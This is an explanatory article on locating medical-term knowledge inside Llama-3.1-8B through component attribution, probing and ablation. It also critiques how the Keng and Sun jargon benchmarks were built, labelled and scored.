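# Locating knowledge of domain terms in a transformer: component attribution and the question of where it is stored

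## What it means to say where a model keeps the meaning of a term

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Models trained on large collections of writing can often define technical terms, including rare ones such as *hydromyelia*, a widening of the canal that runs through the spinal cord. If the prompt names the term without explaining it, the definition has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Researchers call knowledge from the weights parametric, to distinguish it from information in the prompt.

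A model's knowledge of a term may depend on some of its weights more than others. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) investigates this in two versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion weights. One version was for general use, and the other had further training on medical text. The terms included words coined for medicine, like *hydromyelia*, and ordinary words with a second, clinical sense, like *tears* of a muscle. The paper concludes that medical training put more emphasis on certain parts of the network without reorganising the knowledge itself. That conclusion assumes we can say where the knowledge was to begin with, but "where" can mean several things.

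### From a term to an answer

Llama-3.1-8B, like most current language models, is a transformer. Before it processes text, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) explains that the most common method, byte-pair encoding, keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. Many medical terms are rare enough to be split. *MedEIR* (2025), a paper on a medical search model, reports that a general-purpose tokenizer splits *cirrhosis* into "ci", "rr" and "hosis", and *gastroesophageal* into seven pieces, starting with "gas". The paper's own tokenizer, built for medicine, keeps both words whole, so the splits reflect the tokenizer's vocabulary. An everyday word like *tears* is more likely to stay whole, and the difficulty is then choosing between its senses.

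Suppose the tokenizer splits *hydromyelia* into the tokens "hydro", "my" and "elia". The model looks up a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, for each token. The starting vector for "elia" is the same in every text and contains no information specific to spinal cords. It then passes through 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) block, for a total of 1,056 components.

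Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position a head computes a set of weightings over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of their vectors, transforms the mix and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Information therefore flows only forwards through the text. The position of "hydro" can never receive anything from "elia", and the three pieces can first come together at "elia", the last of them. MLP blocks move nothing between positions. An MLP block takes the vector at one position, after the heads in its layer have added to it, applies a nonlinear transformation and adds the result at the same position. So within each layer:

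new vector = old vector + outputs of the 32 heads + output of the MLP block

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total at the final position of the prompt by an output matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities.

Because the final vector is a sum, the logits are a sum too, if one treats a rescaling step (normalisation) as fixed. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

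logits = (starting vector + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) × output matrix

A component's direct contribution to the answer is the part of a logit that it adds itself. A component can also affect the answer indirectly by changing what later components receive.

### Forming the meaning, fetching it and writing the answer

In one of Keng and Sun's tests, the prompt contains a term, a passage from a patient's record and five candidate definitions, and the model must reply with a letter from A to E. Answering such a question about *hydromyelia* involves at least three tasks, which may happen in different components.

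The meaning of *hydromyelia* has to form somewhere, most plausibly at its last piece, "elia". Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last piece of a multi-token word, inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word, and checked whether the full word came out. In Llama2-7B, an older model of similar size, this worked for 64% of words when the vector came from layers 5 to 7, and no layer worked for 22.6% of words. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that the pieces start to be joined in the second layer of the same model (layer 1, counting from zero), where attention carries a signal from the earlier piece and the MLP block combines it with the last one. Both results concern the identity of a word more than its meaning, since a model could repeat *hydromyelia* correctly and still pick the wrong definition. Busigin and Pinter's method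 also needs words that the tokenizer can keep whole, for comparison, which excludes most rare technical terms.

The model then has to retrieve the part of that meaning relevant to the question. Defining the term and naming the specialist who treats the condition require different associations, and if the question comes after the term, nothing computed at the term's position can depend on the question. Attention heads at later positions have to move information from "elia" to either the candidate definitions or the end of the prompt. To separate this step from the others, researchers intervene at chosen layers and positions, as in causal tracing, which restores activations piece by piece in a run with a corrupted prompt.

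Finally, the model has to turn a match between term and definition into a letter. A component that raises the logit of B whenever the second option fits would be just as useful in an exam on contract law. Keng and Sun's measurements mostly concern this last step. They scored each component by how often its direct contribution favoured the correct letter. The high scorers were in layers 17 to 31, and the lower layers scored close to zero. One would expect this pattern even if the lower layers alone formed the meaning, because the direct contribution of a component that only feeds later components need not favour the correct letter. Keng and Sun acknowledge in a footnote that their method does not capture indirect effects and that their conclusion about reorganisation applies only to direct contributions. A high score also doesn't isolate the step of writing the letter, since a late head may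 fetch information and write the letter at once.

### Four claims about a component

Suppose the step is settled. "The knowledge is in this component" can still mean any of these, in rising order of ambition:

1. Information about the term can be read off the component's activations.
2. The component pushes the output towards the right answer.
3. The behaviour fails without the component.
4. The component's weights hold the association between the term and its meaning.

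Activations are the numbers that a network computes on a particular text. To show that they carry some information, a researcher records them for many terms, trains a small classifier (a probe) to predict a property of the terms from them, and tests the probe on terms it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues did this with 10,000 English words and 10,000 nonwords made by shuffling word pieces. Their probe distinguished words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy using the vector at the last piece, but only 61% using the vector one piece earlier. The earlier position was a sensible control, because a probe that relied only on common sequences of pieces should have been nearly as accurate there.

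A good probe shows that the property can be predicted from the activations. But the information that a word is medical might be present in dozens of places where nothing downstream depends on it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, note that researchers often pair probing with an intervention for this reason. In the philosophical literature, *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from Harding that makes the same distinction: activations represent a property for a task only if the system uses the information in performing that task.

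To test whether a component pushes the model toward the correct answer, one multiplies the component's output by the output matrix and counts how often, over many questions, the correct letter has the highest logit of the five. The count has to exceed both chance and what the component would score by favoring the same letter regardless of the question. This test is more informative than a probe because it shows that the component moves the answer, but it doesn't show how the component got the information.

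Ablation tests whether a component is necessary by removing its output, or replacing it with an uninformative value, and checking how the answers change. When Keng and Sun removed their twenty highest-scoring components together, both models fell to chance on the definition test (20%, with five options), while removing random components lowered accuracy more gradually. So the high scorers matter as a group. But accuracy would also fall to chance if some of those components were needed for answering *any* question with a letter. To show that they are necessary for term knowledge specifically, one has to show that the models can still answer comparable questions on other subjects after the same removal. If accuracy holds up after an ablation, the model may still have been using the removed component, because other components may be able to replace it.

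The claim that a component stores a term's meaning is about weights, so it needs evidence about weights. At a minimum, changing the component's weights should change the meaning the model gives for *hydromyelia* across different phrasings and question formats, without affecting related terms. Even that falls somewhat short of proof, because an edit can override an association stored elsewhere.

Readability, push and necessity can all be true of a component whose weights contain nothing about the term. What a component adds to the residual stream depends on two things:

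output = g(input, weights)

Probing, direct contributions and ablation all examine a component's output, and none of them shows whether the link between *hydromyelia* and the spinal cord came from its weights or was already in its input. Suppose an MLP block in layer 5 adds the spinal-cord association at "elia". Later layers compare it with the five definitions and mark the one that matches. A head in layer 20, at the end of the prompt, attends to the marked definition and copies its letter. A probe on that head's output will find the right answer, the head's direct contribution will favour the right letter, and removing the head will ruin performance on the test. Yet the head's weights hold a general routine for finding a mark and copying a letter, which would work for any term in any subject. The layer-5 block, which does hold the association, scores near zero on direct contribution, and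 removing it may do little damage if another block holds the same association. Ranking components by their effect on the answer can therefore miss where the association is stored.

### Where the idea of storage came from

Researchers had reasons to suspect the MLP blocks in particular. These blocks contain about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer, and their arithmetic resembles a memory. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the designers of the transformer had already pointed out the resemblance in 2017. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, turned it into an empirical programme. Leaving out constant terms, they wrote the block as

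MLP(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ) vₙ

Here x is the incoming vector. Each key k is a fixed vector of weights, and the product x·k measures how well the input matches it. The function f typically sets negative matches to zero. Each value v is another fixed vector, which the block adds to the output in proportion to the match. The MLP's keys and values are candidates for parametric knowledge because they are weights, whereas attention heads compute their keys and values from each text. Llama models use a variant with an extra gate, in which the product of two matches sets the strength of each value, but the output is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors.

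The formula holds for any such block, whatever it has learned, so the interesting part is what the keys and values contain. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 training passages that most strongly matched each key. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers these were mostly surface patterns, such as passages ending in the same word, and in the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues checked how often a value's top-ranked token was the one that followed the passage best matching its key. The rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to 3.5% above them. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but it hardly suggests that each key-value pair, or memory, holds a separate entry that can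 be looked up. A typical input also activated hundreds of these memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in that layer.

Researchers still disagree about how literally to describe MLP blocks as memory. Kaplan and colleagues found that for 85% of the words they examined, an MLP block added a vector favouring the whole word before that word became readable in the residual stream, and they describe this as retrieval from the block's weights. Busigin and Pinter disagree, at least about discrete lookup. They scaled the output of one early MLP block up from zero and found that the reconstruction of the word improved smoothly until the block was at its normal strength, with no sudden jump to suggest that an entry had been retrieved. This evidence seems weaker than they take it to be, because scaling a vector after the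 block has produced it would probably give a smooth curve however the block produced it. The two positions may also be closer than they sound, since Kaplan and colleagues mean a "soft" lexicon that blends several vectors for each word.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went further and looked for the location of individual facts. A neuron, in this usage, is one key together with its value. They gave BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, sentences like "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal level in twenty steps:

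score = normal activation × average slope of the correct answer's probability along the way

They then kept the high-scoring neurons that recurred across different wordings of the same fact. This left about four neurons per fact, but that number is weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts, because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average lay between two and five. Setting the activations of these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons picked by activation alone had almost no effect.

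Dai and colleagues hypothesized that MLP blocks store facts, but these figures support only the weaker claim that the model's answers depend partly on certain neurons. Zeroing a neuron's activation, a form of ablation, tests whether the answer depends on that neuron, and a 29% drop leaves most of the answer's probability in place. Pairs of facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, also shared 1.23 neurons on average, against 0.09 for pairs with different relations, so some of the neurons the method finds may relate more to "capital of" than to Dublin. Dai and colleagues also made preliminary attempts to update facts by rewriting the values of these neurons. Those attempts are closer to a test of storage, but later researchers have disputed how much they show.

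## Building a test of whether a model knows a term

Dai and colleagues could score neurons because each of their prompts had one blank with one right word. A request to define *hydromyelia* has no single right first word. A correct definition could begin "A widening of", "Hydromyelia is" or "Abnormal enlargement". If the model's first token is "A", breaking down the logit of "A" shows which components contributed to starting with an article. The tokens that carry the content come later, and each depends on both the prompt and the words the model has already written.

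Attribution is much simpler if the answer is a single token from a short list fixed in advance. Every component then makes a direct contribution to each possible answer at the same position, and the correct token doesn't depend on how the model would word a free-form answer. Keng and Sun get such answers by using multiple choice. Their five-option definition test is called Jargon Understanding (JU). In their other test, Jargon Identification (JI), the model classifies a term in a given passage as jargon (A) or not (B). They compare the logits of the permitted letters at the end of the prompt and count the highest as the answer, so the model doesn't generate any text.

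### What a letter leaves out

Recognising a definition is easier than producing one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that a free answer has to be correct, while a multiple-choice answer only requires telling the correct option from a few wrong ones. They graded one model on hard mathematics problems in several ways, using a rule-based check of its free answers as the standard. Multiple choice agreed poorly with that standard (0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and in 85% of the mismatches it marked the model correct when the standard marked it wrong. When a small second model compared the free answers with a reference answer, agreement rose to 0.97.

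The difference is large in medicine too. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models 2,576 exam questions with and without the answer options. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options, and two models specialised for medicine lost the most (40.0 and 37.6 points). They suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. This explanation seems shaky, because on one of the three question sets the smaller medical model lost only 28.4 points, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B lost 34.7.

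Some of the overall drop probably has little to do with knowledge. An exam question can have several defensible answers without its options, and Chandak and colleagues filtered out such questions before their own human grading. "What does *hydromyelia* mean?" is less open-ended than most exam questions, so the drop might be smaller for definitions. Keng and Sun did not test models on JU without its options, so the size of the drop there is unknown.

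When the test is multiple choice, attribution credits components that help compare the options as well as those that supply the term's meaning. One compromise would be to have the model also write a free-form definition of each term, grade those definitions against a reference, and run the attribution only on terms the model answers correctly in both formats.

### From hospital records to 8,072 entries

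The terms come from a dataset that Yao, Kantu and colleagues (2023) describe in *README*. Six experts from fields such as medicine, nursing and biochemistry read sentences from anonymised hospital records. They marked the terms that someone with no more than a seventh-grade education (about age 13) would find hard, and wrote a plain definition for each. They produced 51,623 pairs of terms and definitions.

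Yao and colleagues then looked up formal definitions automatically in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of biomedical vocabularies. Some terms had several definitions. For multi-word terms, the program joined the definitions it found for the parts and left any word without a definition unchanged. GPT-3.5 checked whether each formal definition was good enough to derive the lay definition from, and rejected most of them. Two medical students reviewed definitions for 500 of the remaining terms and judged all of them at least broadly accurate.

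Keng and Sun started from the surviving 113,659 mentions and merged repeated entries and near-identical definitions, which left 8,072. They wanted terms whose medical meaning is really specialised, so they compared each UMLS definition with the definitions of the same word in Wiktionary, the open online dictionary. They first set aside any Wiktionary definition that carried one of 17 tags, such as "medicine", "anatomy" or "jargon", and treated the rest as conventional meanings. To compare definitions they used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for identical ones. For each term they computed

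closeness = highest cosine similarity between the UMLS definition and any conventional Wiktionary definition

A term with closeness below 0.5 stayed in the jargon set, and any other term went into a non-jargon set. Keng and Sun chose 0.5 by inspecting examples. The final jargon set had 5,977 entries and the non-jargon set had 2,095.

JU uses only the jargon set, with 4,183 items for training and 1,495 for testing. Keng and Sun used the training items to fit component weights and kept the model frozen. To find wrong options for an item, they ranked the other definitions in the training pool by similarity to the right one. They skipped any with a similarity above 0.9, which might be the same definition in other words, and took the next four. They spread the right answers evenly over the five letters, so a model that always chose C would score 20%.

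One JU item is about *aorta*. The accompanying passage describes a surgeon threading a catheter through the thoracic aorta and into a branch of the abdominal aorta. The options, slightly shortened, are:

- A) the main trunk of the systemic arteries
- B) the continuation of the subclavian artery, supplying the upper limb, chest and shoulder
- C) the venous trunk returning blood from the head, neck, arms and chest
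- D) the venous trunk receiving blood from the legs, pelvis and abdomen
- E) an arterial trunk containing parts of the posterior tibial and fibular arteries

The answer is A. To get it right, a model has to know more than that the aorta is a blood vessel.

The JI test has 2,990 items, half from each set. One item gives the term *stable* with a passage from a patient's notes, which says that his remaining problems, including high blood pressure, are stable and that he is eating well enough not to need a feeding tube. The model has to say whether *stable* is medical jargon in this passage. The prompt defines medical jargon as specialised terminology that a layperson would probably not understand. The filter presumably put *stable* in the non-jargon set, because its clinical meaning is close to its ordinary one.

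### How the two models did

The general-purpose model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions. The medical one is Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical. Keng and Sun tested both with their original prompts and with several variants, changing one thing at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt | JU: Instruct | JU: UltraMedical | JI: Instruct | JI: UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
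| Original | 76.1 | 74.1 | 58.8 | 53.1 |
| No "clinical assistant" role | 74.7 | 74.4 | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| Question reworded | 76.3 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 51.0 |
| Jargon defined differently | – | – | 60.2 | 51.5 |
| Yes and no swapped | – | – | 58.1 | 53.9 |

On JU, the two-point difference is 29 of 1,495 items. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (73.8 to 78.2 for Instruct, 71.8 to 76.3 for UltraMedical), but both models answered the same items, so a paired test could detect a smaller difference. Keng and Sun report a paired test only for JI. Without the sentence that casts the model as a clinical assistant, the gap shrinks to four or five items. The safest reading is that UltraMedical's medical training brought no gain on JU, and it is unclear whether the training did any harm there.

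MedLingo, an open-ended test introduced in *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025), gave similar results. It has 100 questions that require a model to expand clinical shorthand such as *creat* (creatine). OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model based on Llama 3 8B, got 64% right, the same as its base. At 70 billion parameters, the medical version scored 80% and its base 83%. Medical versions of the older Llama 2 improved on their bases, in one case from 61% to 84%. So medical training can teach a model terms, and the small or absent gains may reflect how much the newer base models already knew. However, 100 questions are too few to reliably detect differences of a few points.

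The JI result is clearer and stranger. Instruct leads UltraMedical by 5.7 points, their intervals don't overlap (57.0 to 60.6 and 51.3 to 54.9), and the lead is at least 4.2 points under every prompt. But neither model does well, since chance is 50%. Of the 1,232 items Instruct got wrong, UltraMedical also missed about 1,035, which is over a third of the test.

The models gave different answers on 565 items, and on 563 of these UltraMedical called the term jargon and Instruct did not. UltraMedical alone was wrong on 368 items, of which 367 were false positives. Instruct alone was wrong on the other 197, of which 196 were false negatives. UltraMedical behaves like Instruct with a lower threshold for calling something jargon. Compared with Instruct, it accepted 13 percentage points more of the terms labelled jargon and 24 points more of the terms labelled non-jargon.

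Accuracy at a single threshold can't show whether UltraMedical has become worse at telling jargon from non-jargon terms or just more likely to answer yes overall. A better measure would be how often a randomly chosen jargon term gets a larger yes-minus-no margin than a randomly chosen non-jargon term, because this doesn't depend on the threshold.

The readiness to say yes could be a preference for the letter A, which means yes in the original prompt. Accuracy hardly changed when the options were swapped, but that doesn't rule out a letter preference. The two classes are equal in size, so a model that always chose A would score 50% in either order. Ruling it out would require knowing whether UltraMedical's errors were still false positives after the swap, and Keng and Sun report only accuracy for the variants.

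UltraMedical was also more confident in its mistakes. On the items that it alone got wrong, the logits of the two letters differed by 3.04 on average, against 1.64 for Instruct's own errors. Considering only those two letters, a difference of 3.04 corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the chosen one, and 1.64 to about 84%. Keng and Sun looked at confidence more generally by sorting predictions into bins and computing the expected calibration error:

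error = sum over bins of (share of items in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Predictions made with 80% confidence add nothing to this sum if 80% of them are correct. Instruct was better calibrated than UltraMedical on both tasks. In the upper confidence bins, UltraMedical's accuracy was lower than its confidence.

### Who decided what counts as jargon

All of these JI results depend on the labels. Every term in the test came from README, so experts had marked all of them as hard for lay readers. The correct answer is nevertheless "no" for 1,495 terms, half of the test, because the Wiktionary filter overrode the experts' markings.

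The prompt is about whether a layperson would understand the term, which is close to the instruction that README's experts followed, but the filter measures whether the term's medical meaning resembles an untagged dictionary definition. If a Wiktionary editor left an obscure medical definition untagged, the filter would match the term to its own technical meaning and label it non-jargon. *Aorta* counts as jargon, presumably because Wiktionary tags it as anatomy, although many people without medical training know the word. Terms with no Wiktionary entry have nothing to match and presumably stay in the jargon set too, which would make long phrases and rare abbreviations more likely to be labeled "yes", whatever they mean.

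Keng and Sun describe UltraMedical's errors as over-classification. Their examples include *elevated*, *consumption*, *vaccination* and *hospitalizations*, which they regard as everyday words or familiar health vocabulary. But Yao and colleagues had told their experts to mark words that are "frequently used in medicine" even when they are not strictly medical, giving *acute*, *intact* and *negative* as examples. *Elevated* is the same sort of word. The experts also had the rule "When in doubt, label the term."

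So on all 367 false positives, UltraMedical agreed with the original annotators and Instruct did not. Under README's labels, the right answer to every JI item would be "yes", and UltraMedical would beat Instruct by about 19 points. This is an inference from Keng and Sun's description of how they built the test, not a result they report. The ranking of the two models on JI therefore depends on whose labels one accepts, but UltraMedical's higher score under README's labels wouldn't show that it is the better judge of jargon, because a model that said yes to everything would score 100%.

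There is a good case for overruling the experts on some terms. Most adults understand *elevated* and *vaccination*, and README's standard was a reader with at most a seventh-grade education. Yao and colleagues also compared their experts with 270 laypeople on 325 candidate terms. The experts marked 91.7% of the terms that the laypeople considered jargon, but they also marked 11.8% of the others. The filter may have caught many of these over-marked terms. But Keng and Sun say they designed it for precision among the terms it keeps as jargon. The non-jargon set is what was left over, so its labels are probably less reliable.

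Some of Instruct's errors are debatable too. It answered no for *dressings* in a passage about a surgical wound, where the label is jargon. Keng and Sun explain this as the model falling back on the culinary sense. That may be right, but the medical sense is also familiar to people who have had a cut bandaged, so Instruct might have interpreted the word correctly and classified it as familiar. We can't tell from the two logits which explanation is right.

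The simplest remedy would be to show lay readers the disputed terms in their passages and ask whether they understand them. Until someone does, the evidence that UltraMedical is overconfident is stronger on JU, where the right answer is a definition and the relabelling plays no part. The doubt about JI's labels also applies to anything Keng and Sun tune or score against them, including the fitted component weights that raise UltraMedical's JI accuracy by three points. Their two controls, a materials-science version of JI and a set of general yes/no questions, use other data, so they don't test these labels.

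### Getting the right definition without knowing the term

JU avoids the relabelling problem, but a model can still choose the correct letter without knowing the term if the passage gives the meaning away. Jia and colleagues found this in an older test of clinical abbreviations, where a note might contain "enterocutaneous fistula" and later "EC fistula". They therefore gave MedLingo's questions as little context as possible. JU's passages also come from hospital records, and a component that picks up such clues would look like one that knows the term.

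Leaving out the passage would be an easy control for *hydromyelia*. It would be less suitable for *tears*, because only the context shows that the clinical sense is meant. For such words it would be better to keep the passage and replace the term with a made-up word. Any accuracy above 20% after that replacement can't come from knowing the term.

A model can also reach the correct answer by elimination. If it knows only that the aorta is a large artery in the trunk of the body, it can discard all four wrong options in the *aorta* item. Near-miss options make elimination harder than random ones would, but a correct answer may still reflect fairly coarse knowledge.

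The near misses also create a clue, because Keng and Sun chose all four for their similarity to the right definition, not to each other. The right definition will therefore tend to be the option most like the others, and a program that picked on that basis might beat the 20% expected from guessing without seeing the term. In the *aorta* item, only A and E share the word "trunk" or some form of "artery" with every other option, which narrows five choices to two.

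Similar clues are common. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick answers from the options alone, and it scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, where chance is 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10% and GPT-4 Turbo was used to write extra wrong options. JU's wrong options are real definitions of other terms, so a model should at least be unable to identify them by a machine-written style.

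When Llama is given the term, it may not use the clues that a trained program can exploit, so the direct check is to run JU with the options only. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has three strong models answer without the question and takes a majority vote. Models were much more accurate on items they could answer from the choices alone, but slightly less accurate on items that the toolkit flagged as containing a shortcut. So success without the question doesn't always mean that the item is flawed. Comparing JU results item by item would be more informative, because it would show which items Llama answers correctly with the term but not without it.

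Finally, the average score doesn't show how common the terms are. Jia and colleagues estimated how often clinical abbreviations appear with their intended meaning in public training collections, compared these estimates with the accuracy of several models, and found correlations from 0.56 to 0.72. Frequency in hospitals was a poor guide to frequency in training text. *AVSS* ("afebrile, vital signs stable") occurs 10,766 times in one set of discharge notes, but Jia and colleagues estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, a collection of several terabytes, use it in that sense. Of the models they tested on it, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it right.

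JU mixes common terms such as *aorta* with rare ones such as *hydromyelia*, and Keng and Sun don't break the results down by frequency. Medical training could improve a model on rare terms and make it slightly worse on common ones, and the average would barely change. The components that matter for *aorta* might then differ from those that matter for *hydromyelia*, and a ranking based on the whole test would mostly reflect whichever kind of term the test has more of. Meta hasn't published Llama 3.1's training text, but term counts from a public text collection would be a reasonable substitute.

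## Splitting the answer into contributions from heads and MLP blocks

Because answers are limited to single letters, a model's choice on JU depends only on five logits at the end of the prompt, and its choice on JI on two. Keng and Sun trace those logits back to individual components with a method that Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) originally developed in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* to study why small changes in a prompt can change a model's accuracy so much.

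### From the final vector to a sum of contributions

At the last position of the prompt, the final residual vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of the 1,056 components. Call these 1,057 vectors z₁, z₂ and so on:

x = z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₀₅₇

Separating the heads' contributions takes a small rearrangement of the usual formula, which joins the outputs of a layer's 32 heads end to end and multiplies the result by one matrix. If we cut that matrix into 32 slices, one per head, and multiply each head's output by its slice, we get 32 vectors that add up to the same output.

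Before computing logits, the model normalises x. Llama models use a method called RMSNorm, which divides x by the root mean square of its 4,096 numbers and then multiplies each number by a fixed weight from training:

normalised x = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x)

Here γ is the list of 4,096 weights, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. RMS(x) depends on all 1,057 vectors together, so it doesn't split into separate parts. But it is a single number, and once the model has processed a given prompt, we know its value. Call that value r. Dividing the whole sum by r is the same as dividing every term by r, so for any token y,

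logit of y = u_y · (γ ⊙ z₁ / r) + u_y · (γ ⊙ z₂ / r) + … + u_y · (γ ⊙ z₁₀₅₇ / r)

where u_y is the vector for y in the output matrix. Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit of y. The terms add up exactly to the model's own logit, and there is nothing to train or estimate. The model also normalises the input to every layer, but it does so before the components compute their outputs, so the z vectors already reflect it.

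Chang and colleagues leave out the starting vector because on its own it did no better than guessing. This was almost inevitable on JU and JI, where the prompt always ends with the same token, so the starting vector at that position favours the same letter on every item. Without the starting vector, 1,056 components remain.

### A small example

Suppose a model has to choose between the labels A and B, and its logits break down like this:

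| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Head 2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| MLP block | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The model answers B. Only the difference between the columns matters, since adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change the choice or the relative probabilities of A and B. Head 1 shifts the difference by 0.8 towards A, head 2 by 0.8 towards B, the MLP block by 0.7 towards B and everything else by 0.1 towards A, which leaves B ahead by 0.6.

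Head 1's contribution alone would give the answer A. The head's component accuracy is the share of test items on which its row favours the correct label.

Chang and colleagues also attach a multiplier w to each component:

logit of y = w₁ × (contribution of component 1) + w₂ × (contribution of component 2) + …

Every multiplier is 1 in the original model. Setting the MLP block's multiplier to 0 leaves 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B, so the answer flips to A. To find good multipliers, they minimise

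loss = −(sum of log P(correct label) over the training examples) + λ × (sum of |w|)

The second term shrinks a component's multiplier towards zero unless the component helps with the labels, and λ sets how strongly. The model stays frozen, so its contributions need computing only once, and the fitting takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor. With 24 labelled examples, this method raised Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on eight tasks to 69.8%, compared with 63.8% when all 24 went into the prompt as worked examples. The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B (79.5% compared with 77.9%).

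Setting a multiplier to 0 is a much milder intervention than ablation. It removes one component's row from the final sum, but later components still receive that component's output. Ablation removes the output from the residual stream, so the other rows can change too.

### What the fixed scale leaves out

The decomposition accounts exactly for the logits the model produced. It predicts less exactly what the logits would be without a component, because removing a component's output also changes r. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in GPT-2 Small, an early model with 124 million weights. For each attention head, they compared the direct contribution under a fixed scale with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and recomputed the normalisation.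 The two differed on average by 49% of the size of the recomputed effect. The difference was zero in a version of the model that they had retrained to work without normalisation.

The 49% error doesn't carry over to component accuracy, because RMSNorm divides all the logits by the same positive number, and changing that number can't change which letter has the highest logit. In the example, recomputing r without the MLP block might turn 1.0 and 0.9 into 1.1 and 0.99, and A would still have the higher logit. The fixed scale does change the size of the gap between logits, so it matters for claims about how strongly a component affects the answer or how confident the model would be without it.

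### Good, bad and biased components

Chang and colleagues applied the method to four models with 7 to 13 billion weights, including Llama-3-8B. The eight tasks ranged from judging the sentiment of film reviews to answering multiple-choice science questions. They ran each task with 15 different prompts, each containing three or four solved examples.

In each model, some single components did at least as well as the whole network. In Llama-2-7B, the best component averaged 66.6% across the tasks and the full model 61.2%. In Llama-3-8B, the averages were 77.0% and 76.3%. These comparisons slightly overstate the components' accuracy, because Chang and colleagues picked the best one using the test items. But luck in picking can't explain most of the result. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, the best component reached 91.7% in the trained Llama-2-7B but only 55.2% in a version with random weights.

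Other components did far worse than chance. The worst one in Llama-3-8B got 9% of the film reviews right. On a two-way choice, that is as informative as getting 91% right, and a negative multiplier would make the component useful. Chang and colleagues looked at the five worst heads on this task in Llama-2-7B. Three of them attended to the labels in the solved examples, usually more to the correct label than to the wrong one, and then lowered the logit of the label they attended to. This may moderate the model's preference for one label. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that late MLP layers in a model with seven billion weights also tend to lower the logit of whichever token the model currently favours. However, the worst heads on Chang and colleagues' other tasks did not behave like these three.

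A third group of components, on average 29.7% of those in Llama-3-8B, favoured the same label on every item in the test. Such a component scores exactly 50% on a balanced two-way test, even if its output differs between the two classes. Suppose a head favours "jargon" by 3.0 when the term is jargon and by 1.0 when it is not. It always answers "jargon", so its component accuracy is 50%, but the size of its preference separates the classes perfectly. If other components offset its constant bias, it could determine the model's answer on every item. A component that favoured "jargon" by 2.0 regardless of the term would also score 50%. It would contain no information about the term, but it could cause many false positives.

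Component accuracy also doesn't measure the size of a contribution. A head that favours the correct letter by 0.01 on every item scores 100% but hardly influences the answer. It would be better to report two more numbers for each component: the average size of its contribution, and how well its contributions separate correct from incorrect options after subtracting its average contribution to each letter. Both are easy to compute from the stored contributions.

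### The maps for JU and JI

Keng and Sun computed component accuracy for all 1,056 components in both models. The five best on each test are below, with accuracy in per cent. L26H3 is head 3 in layer 26, and MLP-29 is the MLP block in layer 29.

| JU: Instruct | JU: UltraMedical | JI: Instruct | JI: UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| L26H3 (75.5) | L31H1 (72.4) | L18H20 (61.3) | L24H24 (58.6) |
| L17H24 (75.5) | L26H3 (71.8) | L25H28 (61.0) | L14H6 (58.5) |
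| MLP-29 (74.5) | MLP-29 (71.4) | MLP-27 (60.6) | MLP-19 (57.9) |
| L31H1 (74.4) | L17H24 (70.9) | L31H1 (60.5) | L24H26 (57.4) |
| L30H27 (71.0) | MLP-28 (70.0) | L22H19 (60.0) | L21H17 (57.3) |
| *Full model (76.1)* | *Full model (74.1)* | *Full model (58.8)* | *Full model (53.1)* |

The strong JU components lie in layers 17 to 31. Keng and Sun describe accuracy in the lower layers as near zero, but they presumably mean no better than chance, since a component whose output didn't depend on the question would still be right about 20% of the time.

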